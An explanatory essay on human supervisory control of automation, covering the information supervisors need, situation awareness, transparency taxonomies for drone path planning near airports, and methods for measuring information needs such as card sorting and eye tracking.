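# What human supervisors need to know about automated systems: goals and expected outcomes, or internal algorithms

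## What does a human supervisor of an automated system need information for?

In supervisory control, a computer carries out a task while a person starts it, monitors its performance, intervenes when something looks wrong and answers for the result. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators in power stations and chemical plants. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the detailed actions and report back in summary. People who supervise machines also give general instructions and receive summaries, and they cannot follow everything the machine does.

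The supervisor repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from what happened. Sheridan's *Automation* adds diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. Some supervisory jobs are very simple. A lift operator who reopens the doors for a hurrying passenger is overriding an automatic system, but needs to know almost nothing about it. In a nuclear plant, the emergency protection trips automatically in an extreme fault, but the operators must take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures from start to finish.

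Sheridan and Hennessy thought an ideal system would give its supervisor all the information appropriate to a particular decision, "but no more". Leaving out the rest is difficult because what is appropriate depends on the decision.

### The supervisor's decisions

A supervisor can accept, reject or adjust what the machine is doing, take over from it, or report a problem to someone else. For example, a supervisor in a chemical plant might choose among these options when an automatic controller is about to raise the temperature of a vessel to speed up a reaction.

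To accept the temperature change, the operator needs to know what the controller is about to do, what the change is for, and whether the vessel will stay within its safe limits afterwards. It hardly matters whether another temperature would have been slightly better. Rejecting the change requires more information, because the operator needs grounds for thinking it will do harm and some idea of what will happen if the temperature stays where it is. The operator may also need to know the controller's reason. Rejection is clearly right if the controller is responding to a sensor that the operator knows is broken, but it could be a bad mistake if the controller is responding to something the operator has missed.

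Adjusting means leaving the automation on and giving it a different target or a tighter limit. To do this, the operator needs to know which settings the controller responds to and, at least roughly, how it will respond.

Taking over is the most demanding of the five. The operator needs to know the current state of the whole process and roughly how much time is left, and needs the skill to run the process by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators who ran plants manually might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller has not had that time to prepare and must act on very little information.

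Reporting can mean calling a more experienced colleague, logging a fault or informing a regulator. The supervisor has to be able to say what happened and when. Somebody also has to find out why, so that it does not happen again, but this need not be the supervisor. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a study for the nuclear industry, distinguishes operators, who have to be able to understand and predict the automation, from licence holders and regulators, who have to be able to trace the cause of a failure.

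### Awareness, mental models, workload and reliance

All five decisions depend on knowing what is currently going on, which researchers call situation awareness. The definition that Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, gave in 1988 is still the usual one, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats it. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. An air traffic controller reaches the first level by seeing two aircraft on a radar screen, the second by realising that they are at the same height and converging, and the third by foreseeing that they will pass dangerously close in three minutes. If a machine is directing the traffic, what happens next depends partly on what the machine does, so the supervisor also needs to know what the machine is doing, what that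 means, and what it will do next.

The National Academies cite 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the count includes only studies that found the link. Critics have also complained that people use the concept circularly, as when an investigator infers from a pilot's mistake that the pilot had lost awareness, and then explains the mistake by that loss. Loss of awareness can explain the mistake only if someone measures awareness separately from performance.

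A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it. It lasts longer than situation awareness, which changes from minute to minute. Drivers who know that their cruise control slows down on sharp bends have a mental model of it, even if they could not describe its software. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes how people use such models to decide where to look and to interpret what they find. A good mental model can therefore replace a lot of the information on the screen, while a wrong one leads people to misread accurate information.

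Every display also affects mental workload, the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and thought. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that more information could raise or lower workload. Operators have to read each added item and fit it in with the rest, but if they can see directly what a machine is doing, they no longer have to work it out from its behaviour.

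A supervisor also needs information to decide how far to rely on the machine. Over-reliance is trusting it where it is likely to fail, which usually shows up as a failure to check it, and under-reliance is distrusting it where it works well. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that operators respond to how trustworthy a system seems, which may have little to do with how trustworthy it is. Operators with too little trust spend their time checking low-level functions, and past some point they prefer to do the job by hand. But Sheridan and Hennessy also cite fairly inexperienced operators who handed a task to a computer when readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. Information should match supervisors' reliance to the machine's actual abilities, which means reducing trust in a poor machine.

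### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Better automation makes much of this harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in a paper that automation researchers still treat as a starting point. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support.

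Automation first erodes operators' skills. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, and will probably have to take over when the process is already going wrong. Knowledge of the process also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

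Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does little to keep them attentive, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

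Bainbridge's deepest objection was that the human monitor has "an impossible task". A computer with fully specified rules applies them faster than a person can, and to more variables at once, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them correctly. Operators can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why a human would be qualified to judge its decisions.

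That may be too strong as a general claim. People can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce the best one. A passenger who could not plan an efficient route across a city can still tell that the taxi is heading for a closed bridge. But Bainbridge also considered operators who have to follow the computer's decisions in detail. She concluded that the computer must then use methods and criteria the operator can understand, and work at a speed the operator can keep up with, even if other methods would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts.

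Later researchers called these difficulties the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have only been watching a process are slow to notice when the automation fails and slow to understand what has gone wrong. Endsley mentions a study that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The figure leaves out accidents that automation prevented, so it doesn't show that pilots should fly by hand. Endsley summarizes the research as an "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must.

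Better information can solve only part of the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies attribute the problem to poor feedback from the machine, but also to lapses in vigilance, misplaced trust and the loss of engagement that comes from having little to do. When automation frees people for other tasks, they naturally turn to those tasks, and a display that explains the machine's behaviour doesn't help a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. The National Academies likewise say that greater transparency in AI systems helps only once a person is paying attention to them.

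### Seeing through and seeing into

"Transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. An engineer may call a remote-controlled robot arm transparent if the operator "sees through" it, forgetting the arm and seeming to handle the distant object directly. In the other sense, a system is transparent if people can see into it and find out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, generally mean the second, but usage has varied. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy wrote of users who can "see through" to the workings of a system, meaning what later writers call seeing into it.

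Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can go wrong when designers choose the first sense. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than on earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff. Boeing wanted the new model to handle like the old ones, so it added software that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The software gave pilots no indication that it was active, and neither the flight crew manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned it. In two fatal accidents, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, faulty sensor readings activated the software, and the pilots fought a system whose purpose and activity they could not see.

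Hidden automation can also work very well. Electronic stability control in cars compensates for a loss of grip without notifying the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to expose its workings, and they warn that showing everything can overload people and distract them from their main task. People need information about automation when they may have to step in. Drivers do not supervise their stability control, but the 737 pilots turned out to be the only safeguard against a failure of the nose-down software, so they needed to know that it was active and what it was doing to the aircraft. They probably could not have used its equations at that moment.

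### Drones near an airport

*Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, studies drone traffic around an airport, a setting that poses the choice between these kinds of information unusually directly. Tower controllers now approve or refuse drone flights in the controlled airspace around an airport such as Rotterdam The Hague, and their workload limits how many drones can fly there at once. Under European plans, software would direct far more drones.

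In the system that Zou studied, the software plans a route for each drone and changes it when a crewed aircraft gets in the way. It treats crewed aircraft as moving obstacles on known paths and must prevent loss of separation, which occurs when a drone and a crewed aircraft are closer than the required minimum distance. Drones avoid one another using onboard equipment. A human supervisor, who may be an air traffic controller or someone with experience of drone operations, watches the traffic on a screen.

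The software routes the drones, and the supervisor can intervene if necessary by issuing instructions or imposing constraints. Zou concentrates on one kind of constraint, the geofence, which closes squares of a grid over the map to drones, so that the software has to find routes around them. The supervisor chooses the restriction but the algorithm determines the new routes, so it helps if the supervisor can guess how the algorithm will react. Zou also simplified the setting by making communication instant and flawless and every position exact, which makes supervision easier than it would be at a real airport. The routing algorithms follow fixed, written procedures, so there is a definite sequence of steps that a supervisor could be shown.

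In an earlier experiment with a system of this kind, some operators asked why the software had sent a drone along one path when they had expected another. The display could show that the software's goal was to keep the drone clear of a landing aircraft, and that the two would have come too close on the expected path. Or it could show which paths the algorithm examined, how it scored each one, and why the chosen path scored best.

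Zou uses "operational transparency" for information about goals and expected outcomes, and "engineering transparency" for information about the internal algorithm. The case for telling supervisors about goals and outcomes is that accepting or rejecting a route is mostly a judgement about what will happen in the air, often made with little time. But supervisors may also have to predict how the algorithm will respond to a geofence, or work out what to do when it finds no safe route, which is the case for showing them the algorithm.

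## What separates information about goals and outcomes from information about internal workings?

The difference is obvious at the extremes. "The drone will pass 1.1 km from the aircraft" describes the airspace, and "the search examined 4,000 grid squares" describes the software. Much of what a display could show lies between these, and researchers have divided it in several ways. In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) present the most detailed division, which they developed for the same airport drone traffic.

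### Seven categories

Zou and Borst organise their categories around the solution that a planning algorithm proposes. The first category is the solution itself, which includes the new path, the old path it replaces, and the planned action at each waypoint, such as a change of heading. The second is the purpose, or what the algorithm is meant to achieve. The third is expected outcomes, which are predictions of what will happen if the drone follows a given path, including where, when and how closely it will pass a crewed aircraft. Together, these three categories make up operational transparency.

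Engineering transparency also has three parts. Explored solutions are the grid squares and possible paths that the algorithm examined. Cost values are the scores the algorithm gave those squares and paths using its cost function, the formula it tries to minimise. The computational process is the step-by-step search, which Zou and Borst would show as an animation.

The remaining category, domain constraints, covers external limits on any solution, such as battery range, wind, the required separation and the boundary of the area where a drone is allowed to fly. Zou and Borst put these in a separate group, domain transparency, between the operational and engineering groups. A supervisor can use the limits to see which paths are possible, and the limits also define the region that the algorithm has to search.

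One way to check the grouping is to imagine an engineer replacing the planner with a different program that returns the same path. The solution, the expected outcomes and the constraints stay the same, while the explored solutions, the costs and the steps of the search may change. This test doesn't settle which group the purpose belongs in, because two programs with different aims can return the same path.

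### Three paths past an aircraft

An invented example shows what each category gives the supervisor. A drone is flying straight to a hospital when a crewed aircraft starts its approach to the airport. The planner must find the fastest path that stays at least 1 km from the aircraft. In symbols, it minimises T(p), the flight time of path p, subject to d(p) ≥ 1 km, where d(p) is the smallest distance between drone and aircraft on that path.

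The direct path takes 480 seconds but passes 0.6 km from the aircraft. A detour to the left takes 560 seconds and passes at 1.1 km, and a detour to the right takes 600 seconds and passes at 2.0 km. The direct path fails the separation requirement, so the planner picks the left detour, which is faster than the right one. Suppose also that the battery has enough charge for 650 seconds.

| Category | What the supervisor learns | How it could change the decision |
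|---|---|---|
| Solution | The drone will leave its direct path and go round to the left | The supervisor may know of a helicopter about to take off on the left |
| Purpose | The planner looks for the shortest flight that stays 1 km clear | The supervisor may care more about a wide margin than a short flight |
| Expected outcomes | Direct path: 0.6 km, a loss of separation. Left detour: 1.1 km, arrival after 560 seconds | A margin of 0.1 km may be too thin |
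| Domain constraints | The drone must stay 1 km clear and has 650 seconds of battery | The right detour would leave only 50 seconds in reserve |
| Explored solutions | The planner also examined a right detour | The supervisor has an alternative to ask for |
| Cost values | Left 560, right 600 | Going right costs only 40 seconds more |
| Computational process | The planner tried the direct path, then left, then right | It could not, unless the search went wrong |

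The expected outcomes are most likely to change the supervisor's mind. If the aircraft drifts 0.2 km towards the drone, the two would come within 0.9 km of each other on the left detour, but would stay 1.8 km apart on the right. A cautious supervisor might gladly give up 40 seconds for the extra distance.

To do so, the supervisor has to know that the right detour exists and that it passes at 2.0 km. The cost values are flight times and don't include that distance. The planner treats separation only as a pass or a fail, so someone who saw just 560 and 600 would conclude that the right detour was worse. Zou and Borst's list of expected outcomes also omits the distance, because it covers only the old path and the proposed one. The predicted result of a rejected alternative doesn't clearly fit anywhere in their scheme, though in this case it could matter more than anything else on the screen.

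Flight times can also make a sound choice look wrong. The direct path is the fastest of the three, so a supervisor who saw the times but not the separation requirement would think the planner had made a mistake.

The order of the search doesn't affect whether the left detour is acceptable. Knowing it helps a supervisor find out why a planner has missed a good path or found none. Zou and Borst give the example of a grid whose squares are too large for the algorithm to find a feasible path. A supervisor who discovers this may stop relying on the planner for the rest of the shift, but still has to decide what to do with the drone already in the air.

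### Goals and expected outcomes

A goal is what the algorithm is meant to achieve, and an expected outcome is a forecast of what will happen. They are easy to confuse because a system that works well usually achieves its goal. A change in the wind can make the forecast wrong without changing the goal. Forecasts can also cover things that nobody aimed at. For example, the left detour leaves 90 seconds of battery, which is an outcome of the planner's choice but not part of its goal.

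Zou and Borst make the same distinction. In their system, the cost function represents the goals, but it covers only some of the things that matter. It is used to find the fastest path and doesn't account for how well that path would hold up if conditions changed. Their outcome display, by contrast, includes the predicted probability of a loss of separation.

A second invented planner shows that the distinction has practical consequences. It maximises the distance from the aircraft while keeping the flight time to 570 seconds or less. The right detour takes too long, and the left detour keeps further away than the other remaining path, so this planner also picks left. Its solution and expected outcomes are identical to the first planner's.

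Now the supervisor decides that the left side is unsuitable and closes it with a geofence. The first planner sends the drone round to the right, 2.0 km from the aircraft. The second planner still can't use the right detour, so it sends the drone along the direct path, 0.6 km from the aircraft. A supervisor who had seen only the forecast for the left detour could not have predicted which route the drone would take.

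People need to know a system's goal to predict how it will respond to a new restriction, but they can judge a single outcome against their own goals. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, say that a gap between what the operator intends and what the system predicts should prompt the operator to consider other plans. The operator can notice that gap without knowing the system's goal.

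Anyone measuring what supervisors need should measure goals and expected outcomes separately. Zou and Borst turned their seven categories into 20 items for a drone display. Of the 11 operational items, eight are expected outcomes (four for the old path and four for the new one), two cover the solution, and one is a goal. An average over these 11 items mostly reflects what people think of the expected outcomes, and it could be high even if nobody cared about the goal.

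### Earlier classifications

Researchers had been sorting this kind of information for decades before anyone applied such categories to drone traffic, and they chose categories that suited their purposes. Chen and colleagues draw on 2004 work by John Lee and Katrina See, who wanted to know what people base their trust in automation on. Lee and See named purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why the designers built the system, and whether people are using it as intended. Process is how the system works, and in particular whether its algorithm suits the situation. Performance is what the system does and how well it does it, including its record so far. Chen and colleagues give the example of an unmanned vehicle that is unreliable on certain terrain but can mark threats accurately with a laser pointer.

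Performance in this sense is a planner's record over many flights, while an expected outcome is a forecast for one flight that has not happened yet. A planner with an excellent record can still propose a bad path on the next flight. The record is a reason to believe the forecast, and without it a supervisor doesn't know how much to trust the forecast.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, focused on robots that work alongside people, mainly in the military, and grouped the information a robot should convey into four models. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the broad rules it follows with people, including whether it might ever override an instruction. The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its mistakes and its abilities in the present conditions. The analytical model covers the principles by which it reaches decisions, and the environment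 model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits. Two further models cover what the robot should show it knows about people, namely how the team divides the work and whether the human is, for example, tired or overloaded.

"Goal" can mean the reason a robot was built, which belongs to the intentional model, or what it is trying to do at the moment, which belongs to the task model. Lyons's example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows that the robot is checking victims for signs of life, but an operator who knows that it should be returning to base can infer that something has probably gone wrong. Knowing that the robot's purpose is to save lives would be little help in either case.

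Lyons also describes a case in which knowing a system's internal workings could change an operator's decision. A robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this, and who learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors, can take more manual control of the robot's navigation. The operator needs to know which inputs the robot uses, but not the details of the calculation.

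Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, based their classification on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting. The first level shows the operator the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The second adds the system's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The third covers projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

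Chen and colleagues drew on Lee and See's distinction, but the two schemes do not match one to one. They include purpose, process and performance in first-level information, counting the system's planning process and current progress as basic facts. They list past performance under both reasoning and projected outcomes. This is defensible, because a record of failures in fog can explain why a system avoids fog and can help predict what will happen if it enters some. But it means that nobody can tell what a display shows just from the level its designers assign to it.

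| Drone-planning category | Bases of trust (2004) | Human–robot models (2013) | Situation-awareness levels (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | Performance, loosely | Task | Goals and actions |
| Purpose | Purpose | Intentional and task | Goals and actions |
| Expected outcomes | No direct match; performance is closest | No direct match; task is closest | Projected outcomes |
| Domain constraints | No direct match | Environment | Reasoning and constraints |
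| Explored solutions | Process | Analytical | Reasoning, in part |
| Cost values | Process | Analytical | Reasoning, where they show trade-offs |
| Computational process | Process | Analytical | Reasoning, in part |

Of the three earlier schemes, only the one from Chen and colleagues has a separate place for the predicted result of an action, but it is vaguer about internal workings. Zou and Borst object that it does not explicitly cover how a system makes its decisions, which users may want to know after a failure. That seems a little harsh, since the second level is supposed to include the "reasoning process". But Chen and colleagues' examples are about fuel, terrain, risk, and what each vehicle can do, and a display could show all of these without showing how the system computes its decisions.

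The top-to-bottom order of the seven categories comes from Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy. In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, Rasmussen and Lind studied event reports and performance in control rooms, and concluded that operators use knowledge of a system at different levels of abstraction, from its purpose through its functions to its physical details, depending on what they think the situation requires. *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* (Rasmussen, 1985) reviews the hierarchy's role in supervisory control.

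Each level in the hierarchy provides the means for achieving the level above. A drone's battery and motors let it fly and steer so that it can deliver medicine safely. An operator who sees the drone drifting off course can work down the levels and find that a motor has lost power. But the hierarchy describes the thing being controlled, not the program controlling it, so it has no column in the table.

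*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses examples from power plants to argue that Rasmussen's levels and the relations between them are only vaguely defined. The same criticism applies to any scheme that borrows the hierarchy's order, including Zou and Borst's, whose seven categories are more convincing as a checklist than as a hierarchy. In their version, a search is a means of finding a path and a path is a means of achieving a purpose, but neither a forecast nor the wind is a means to anything in this sense. They also pair each operational category with an engineering one. It makes sense to pair the solution with the explored solutions and the purpose with the cost values, but it is hard to see what expected outcomes have in common with the computational process.

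### Border cases

A cost function is the clearest example of information about both goals and internal workings. "Minimise flight time" is both the planner's goal and a line in its code, and researchers have classified such formulas both ways. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had people choose between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of an automated adviser. The display showed how much weight each mission gave to speed, fuel and avoiding discovery, for example 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Tatasciore and colleagues treated information about these weights as roughly equivalent to Chen and colleagues' first level, which covers goals. Zou and Borst classified cost values as internal workings, although the people they surveyed tended to group them with the system's goals.

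It is probably best to separate the formula from the scores it produces. A supervisor can learn the planner's goal from the formula, put into words, and can see from the scores how the planner ranked particular paths. In the three-path example, the scores also have a meaning of their own, because a score of 560 is a prediction that the flight will take 560 seconds. If the formula added 50 points for every turn, a left detour with three turns would score 710, which isn't a prediction of anything. The supervisor could use that number only to compare paths, and only after learning how the formula worked.

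A stated goal can also be less accurate than the formula. The designers may have wanted "safe and efficient delivery", but the first planner minimises time and scores all distances above 1 km equally. A supervisor who reads "safe" on the screen might expect it to choose 2.0 km over 1.1 km when doing so adds only 40 seconds. The more exact wording looks more technical, but it describes the goal better.

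"Why path A rather than path B?" is a natural question for a supervisor, and Zou and Borst put it to their participants to get them thinking about what information they would need. The right kind of answer depends on why the planner rejected path B. The planner chose the left detour over the direct path because the direct path would have led to a loss of separation, and this expected outcome fully explains the choice. It chose the left detour over the right because the left had the lower value, 560 against 600. The right detour is much safer and only slightly slower, so this choice would be puzzling from the outcomes alone, and the supervisor also needs to know what the planner was minimising.

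Some displays can show why a system made a choice without giving any scores. Chen and colleagues describe a map for choosing among unmanned vehicles. A larger icon means the vehicle would arrive sooner, and a more opaque icon means it is better equipped for the task. An operator who wonders why the system did not send the nearest vehicle can see from its faint icon that it is less well equipped.

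Chen and colleagues class that display as rationale, the "why" behind an action, but a rationale can contain almost any of the seven categories. "The drone is going left because the direct path would pass 0.6 km from an aircraft and the limit is 1 km" combines a solution, an outcome and a constraint, with nothing about the algorithm. "The drone is going left because that path had the lower cost of the two that passed the separation test" is also a rationale, but it is almost entirely about the algorithm. When researchers report that people want or benefit from a rationale, readers can infer little about operational and engineering transparency unless the researchers describe what the rationale contained.

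Confidence is hard to classify because people use the word for several things. A drone display could show that a path has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a loss of separation, that the wind forecast is unreliable, or that the planner is only somewhat confident in its recommendation. The first is an expected outcome, and the second concerns the environment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft studied the third. They acknowledge that it overlaps with projected outcomes, but they treat it as separate from transparency because it expresses statistical uncertainty about the advice and gives no insight into how the system reached it. They also distinguish it from uncertainty about the environment, which makes the system's inputs less reliable but doesn't indicate how likely the final advice is to be right. For example, if fog makes the speed of both vehicles uncertain, the better choice may still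 be obvious.

Chen and colleagues group uncertainty about predictions with the predictions themselves, which suits the drone example. If the forecast of 1.1 km could be off by 0.2 km either way, the true distance could be between 0.9 and 1.3 km, so the path might break the 1 km limit. With the same error, the right detour gives 1.8 to 2.2 km, well above the limit. Without the error range, both paths would appear to meet the limit.

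Domain constraints are meant to sit on the border between the two kinds of information, and their usefulness to a supervisor depends on how a designer displays them. Zou and Borst compare two ways of showing how far a drone can fly, a battery symbol and an ellipse on the map. The ellipse contains every point that the drone could pass through and still reach its destination. In still air, these are the points whose distance from the drone plus distance from the destination is no more than the drone's remaining range. The ellipse shows whether a detour is possible, which a supervisor with only the battery symbol would have to work out. It also shows why the algorithm never searched beyond a certain point.

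The separation requirement appears twice in Zou and Borst's scheme, as a domain constraint and as the "conflict-free" part of the planner's purpose. They also count the constraints in both groups when they compare average ratings for operational and engineering transparency. This fits their view of constraints as common ground, but it brings the two averages closer together, which makes any real difference between the groups look smaller.

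Knowing the constraints behind a plan also helps when the supervisor has information the system lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, in which Chen's group restated their model in 2018, imagines a system that reports three constraints behind its plan. An operator with access to intelligence reports realises that one of them is unimportant and tells the system to ignore it. If the operator had known only the plan and its expected outcome, they might have accepted a worse plan than necessary.

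### Types of information, not steps

Researchers put the same kinds of information in different orders, so designers cannot make a system more transparent simply by moving up a single scale, as words such as "level" and "hierarchy" suggest they can. Chen and colleagues put goals first, then reasoning, then outcomes. Zou and Borst put outcomes well before the algorithm's workings. They also describe ARTIMATION, a European research project on air traffic control that had three displays. The most basic showed only the proposed solution, and the next was a heat map of the trajectories the algorithm had explored. The step-by-step preview of the solution came after this view of the algorithm's exploration, in the fullest display, which also explained the alternatives.

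Chen and colleagues described their levels of transparency as "simply different aspects", not as stages that build on one another. They said that an operator who is short of time might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. The 2018 restatement calls the levels "three independent levels". In Endsley's theory, by contrast, the levels of situation awareness do build on one another, since people have to perceive things before they can understand them.

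Experimenters have still mostly treated these kinds of information as steps. All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared less information with more, adding each new kind to what was already on the display. If people do better when projected outcomes are added to goals and reasoning, such an experiment can't show whether outcomes would have helped as much without the reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues also note an earlier review's finding that researchers using the three-level model had disagreed about which information belonged at which level, so "level two" may mean different things in different experiments.

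One experiment in the 2018 restatement gives another reason to doubt the ladder. Participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Adding predictions to a display that already showed the robot's goals and reasons helped participants predict what it would do, and also helped them understand the reasons for its actions. This may be because seeing that a route would save fuel makes it easier to see why the robot took it.

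Bhaskara (2017), in a review for Australia's defence science agency, noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best results and called for research into which type of information helps in which situation. Zou and Borst cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues for the point that projected outcomes may be a type of information rather than a higher level of transparency. Testing this would take an experiment that shows one group only goals and outcomes, another only goals and reasoning, and a third all three.

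## How can a supervisor's need for information be measured?

"Need" can mean what people say they want, what they look at when they have the choice, or what improves their decisions. These can differ. A drone supervisor might tell an interviewer that she must be able to see how the planner searched for a path, never open that display during a shift, and still make better decisions in an experiment that keeps it on the screen. Researchers measure the three with different methods, so a finding that supervisors "need" some kind of information is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

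### What people say they need

In cognitive task analysis, an analyst interviews experienced operators, often about real incidents, and asks what they were trying to achieve, what they had to decide, and what they needed to know to decide it. The analyst then charts the goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires, and other operators correct the chart. For example, a drone supervisor who has to keep drones clear of landing aircraft must decide whether to accept a detour, and for that needs to know how close a drone is predicted to come to an aircraft, and when. Researchers have used the same approach to find out what navigators need from automatic collision avoidance on ships.

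Experts can't describe much of what they do, so their accounts leave things out. If the system doesn't exist yet, they also have no incidents to recall. An analysis that begins with the operator's goals tends to conclude that the operator needs to know about goals and outcomes, because a goal like "keep the drones clear" gives the analyst little reason to ask about the order in which a program searched a grid. The analyst has to ask separately about times when the automation fails.

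Interviews can also bring up things that researchers didn't think to ask about. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had 12 students think aloud while using a program that estimated the mood of their writing. When the program coloured individual words to show how it had scored them, several students objected that it treated "I" as slightly negative. The score was reasonable, because people in a low mood do use "I" more, but the explanation made it look wrong. A questionnaire about usefulness would probably have missed this. However, having to talk adds to people's mental load and can change how they do the task, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

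Rating scales are quicker and give numbers that researchers can compare. Participants typically score each item from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful". Nothing stops them from giving everything a high score, but each item on a real screen takes up space and attention. Asking people to choose the five items they would keep would be closer to the choice a designer has to make.

Sorting shows which items people think belong together. Suppose four supervisors each sort five cards into as many groups as they like. The cards are labeled with the predicted distance from an aircraft, the time of closest approach, the planner's goal, its cost scores and its search steps.

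| Supervisor | Groups |
|---|---|
| Anna | distance, time / goal, scores, search |
| Ben | distance, time, goal / scores, search |
| Carla | distance, time / goal, scores / search |
| David | distance, time / goal, scores, search |

The researcher then counts how many supervisors put each pair in the same group. The result is a weighted matrix.

| | Distance | Time | Goal | Scores | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
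| Distance | – | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | 4 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Scores | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Search | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | – |

Zou and Borst used Walktrap to derive groups from such a matrix. Pons and Latapy devised this method in *Computing communities in large networks using random walks* to find tightly connected parts of large networks. It treats the cards as points in a network and the counts as the strength of the links between them. The method uses a walker that moves from card to card at random, taking strong links more often than weak ones. The walker goes from "distance" to "time" four times out of five. From "goal", the chances are 3/7 for "scores", 2/7 for "search" and 1/7 for each of the two forecasts. Short walks tend to get trapped among cards that people often sorted together, which gives the method its name.

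Two cards are close if walkers who start from them end up in much the same places. The distance between cards i and j is

r(i, j) = √ Σₖ (Pᵢₖ − Pⱼₖ)² / d(k),

where Pᵢₖ is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at k after a fixed number of steps, and d(k) is the total strength of the links at k. Dividing by d(k) stops well-connected cards from dominating the sum. Pons and Latapy also link every point to itself, so the walker can stay put. If that link has strength 4 here (all four supervisors necessarily put each card with itself) and the walk has two steps, "goal" is about 0.05 from "scores" and 0.18 from "distance".

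Walktrap starts with every card in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Here it joins "distance" to "time", then "scores" to "search", and then adds "goal" to the second pair. Further merging would put every card in one group, so the method needs a rule for choosing the best stage. The usual measure is modularity, the share of link strength that falls inside the groups minus the share that would fall there by chance. With two groups, the inside share is 12/14, or 0.86, and the share expected by chance is 0.54, so the modularity is 0.32. Leaving "goal" on its own gives only 0.16. The best grouping therefore has two groups, one with the forecasts and one with the goal and the algorithm's workings.

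That answer leaves out Ben's view, although he is a quarter of the sample. The groups also don't measure importance, since people can agree on which cards belong together without wanting the information on any of them. They don't determine the layout of a screen either. Zou and Borst suggest that their groups show which items operators prefer to see at the same time, but people may well group two items because they are alike, in which case showing both could waste space.

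### What people use

An experimenter can measure use by letting people open and close displays as they work and recording the time of every click. The log shows how long each display was open and how often someone asked for more detail. Zou recorded both in a drone traffic simulator. Starting with every display closed is best, because people often leave a screen as they find it.

Total viewing time can understate the value of a display that matters only occasionally. In a five-minute session, a supervisor might have the distance forecast open for 240 seconds and the search display for 15, which makes the forecast look sixteen times as useful. But if all 15 seconds came straight after the planner failed to find a path, the search display may have been the only thing that helped at the worst moment of the session. Analysts should therefore split the log at events such as failures and alarms.

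People may also leave a display open without reading it. Eye tracking is a closer measure because it records where people look and for how long. A good reason to use it, noted in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-ray reading, is that a person's final decision doesn't reveal whether they went back to the original image to check the AI's advice.

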